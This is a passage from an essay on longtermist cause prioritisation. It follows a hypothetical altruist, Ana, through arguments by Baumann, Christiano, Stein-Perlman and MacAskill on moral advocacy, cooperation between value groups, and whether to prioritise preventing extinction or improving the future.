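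Baumann makes a similar distinction between advocacy that encourages reflection and advocacy that only promotes a conclusion, but he doubts that even the second kind is zero-sum. He argues that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare, and that someone who takes up effective altruism might otherwise have been an egoist. This argument works well for recruits who would have spent their resources on themselves, but less well for those who would have supported another cause, because that cause loses a supporter. Baumann accepts that groups compete when they appeal to the same kind of person, though he thinks the main obstacle is that few people are strongly altruistic or reflect much on philosophy.

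He also notes that in ordinary politics, parties promote their own values first and strike compromises in parliament afterwards. He considers this robust, though not ideal. In the model, all ten groups would have spent their budgets on recruiting before reaching parliament, so a rule that limited campaigning in advance would leave them all better off.

Baumann's best argument for advocacy may be that it can do a lot of good without converting most people. Even societies that care fairly little about animals require slaughterhouses to stun them before killing them, which he thinks prevents a large share of the suffering that would otherwise occur. If small amounts of concern bring the largest benefits, Ana could gain a lot from a slight increase in other people's concern for animals or digital minds. That concern would have to be consistent, because people who love dogs often do nothing for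 pigs. Advocacy could also help even if values later revert, since the people it recruits might shape important technologies in the coming decades. Baumann is unsure whether advocacy is better than working on those technologies directly.

The Sentience Institute tentatively recommends prioritizing work to widen humanity's moral circle to include sentient beings who now receive little consideration over the technical work of making AI do what its designers want. This is reasonable if most of Ana's expected loss comes from powerful people ignoring such beings. If she mainly expects AIs with alien goals to take control, she should rank the technical work higher, because kinder humans couldn't protect anyone if they had no power.

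Stein-Perlman restates the cooperative case as a choice between growing a pie and claiming a larger share of it. Growing the pie includes preventing a takeover by AI or by a small group of humans, protecting deliberation, solving coordination problems, and studying how to do philosophy well. Much of his case consists of passages from Christiano. In one of them, Christiano argues that people who didn't know which group they would belong to would want every group to grow the pie, because everyone gains on average.

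Christiano also argues for cooperation on the grounds that similar people make similar choices. Most people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a perfect copy of themselves made a few seconds earlier, because the copy would probably choose as they do. He asks how long the two would have to live apart before that stopped being true, and he would often cooperate even without a realistic hope that the other side will reciprocate. In his original essay, Tomasik had doubted that the choices of groups with different values are correlated closely enough for this to work. He thought that even if nine friends copied his decision, the overall risk of extinction would barely change.

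The post also gives a practical reason that doesn't depend on any theory of choice. Christiano is glad to work on a cause that most people believe is good, because they are more willing to approve of it and help. He thinks this effect is large, since much of what altruists can hope to achieve depends on the rest of the world's support. A group with a billionth of all power has little chance of winning a contest over values, but it might persuade a government to spend slightly more on preventing pandemics.

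A reader of the post objects that the biggest winners are often people who praise growing the pie while preparing to take it for themselves. For example, a founder can recruit talented people by promising to benefit everyone and then keep control of what they build. A commenter on *Effective Altruism and Free Riding* argues that if everyone else always acts uncooperatively, you should too. Stein-Perlman accepts that it may be right to use some resources to claim one's share and to reciprocate.

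The reader's remedy is to make cooperation safer. Free software licences prevent a project's leader from simply shutting out the developers once the work is done, and cooperatives prevent an owner from dismissing early employees and keeping the value they created. Ana could support similar rules for powerful AI, such as limits on what any one company or government may do with it alone. These rules would help everyone achieve more without leaving the gains to whoever is most willing to break a promise.

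### When preventing extinction comes first

Efforts to improve the future that survivors would have compete with work on survival, which seems the obvious shared project. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future if humanity survives, using as examples an 80% chance and 10% of the best possible value. Making survival certain would raise the product from 0.08 to 0.1, a gain of 25%. Making a surviving future as good as possible would raise the product to 0.8, a tenfold increase. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* also makes the point that the size of the risk limits what survival work can gain.

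But a larger possible gain may be harder to achieve. According to the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that it is difficult to know how to improve the future. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, conclude only that the two kinds of work have comparable priority, while *The Case for Trying to Make Good Futures Better* argues that additional effort should go to improving good futures.

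Ana can compare the value of raising the chance of survival with the value of raising her overlap for particular projects. If the chance of survival is 80%, adding one percentage point is worth 0.01 times her overlap, the same as raising the overlap by 1.25% of its current level. If her overlap is 0.18, that is an increase of about 0.002. If it is 0.001, the increase is only about 0.00001, and recruiting a few allies might be enough to achieve it. *Should we expect moral convergence?* gives a more extreme comparison. If the chance of convergence is 50%, it seems hard to deny that the priority is to avoid extinction, permanent collapse and locked-in values, and leave the rest to future people. If the chance is one in a billion, another percentage point of survival adds only one in a hundred billion to the chance of the best outcome.

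In the second case, the draft suggests that altruists might do better to reinvest their resources until they control a significant share of the world's wealth, and then use it to steer the future, even if they missed 99% of the opportunities to reduce existential risk in the meantime. But the plan works only if their values survive the generations this takes and rivals with the same plan don't grow their wealth faster.

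| Ana's estimate of her overlap | Work it favours |
|---|---|
| High whoever is in charge | Preventing extinction, with little advocacy |
| High only if people reflect well | Preventing extinction and early lock-in, and protecting open deliberation |
| Low, but with good prospects for trade | Spreading power, enforcing agreements and preventing threats |
| Low, with few allies and little to trade | Persuading more people, mainly by argument |
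| Below zero | Preventing the worst outcomes before making survival more likely |

Broad convergence also makes human extinction less bad. According to the draft, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, aliens might settle the same galaxies, or AI systems might replace humans. If all of them would reach the same moral view, some of the value would survive without humanity. In Ana's estimate, broad convergence contributes 0.15 and human convergence 0.03. If successors would recover 80% of the value under broad convergence, humanity's survival would add only 0.03 in that scenario too, and the two scenarios would matter equally to the case for preventing extinction. Stein-Perlman thinks other humans and aliens are more likely to share his reflective values than AIs that seize power are, so Ana shouldn't count on an AI takeover to preserve much of the value.

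The last row of the table is the most difficult. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that if the future could easily be worse than nothing, efforts that only increase humanity's expected power could do harm. If threats make the no-convergence scenario bad enough, Ana's mean falls below zero, and on that estimate a safer path to space would make things worse by her standard.

She would still have good reasons not to work against survival. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, so she would be imposing an irreversible loss on them. A small change in any of her guesses could also make her estimate positive again. She could instead work to prevent cruelty and threats, which would improve the future whether her estimate was −0.02 or 0.18.
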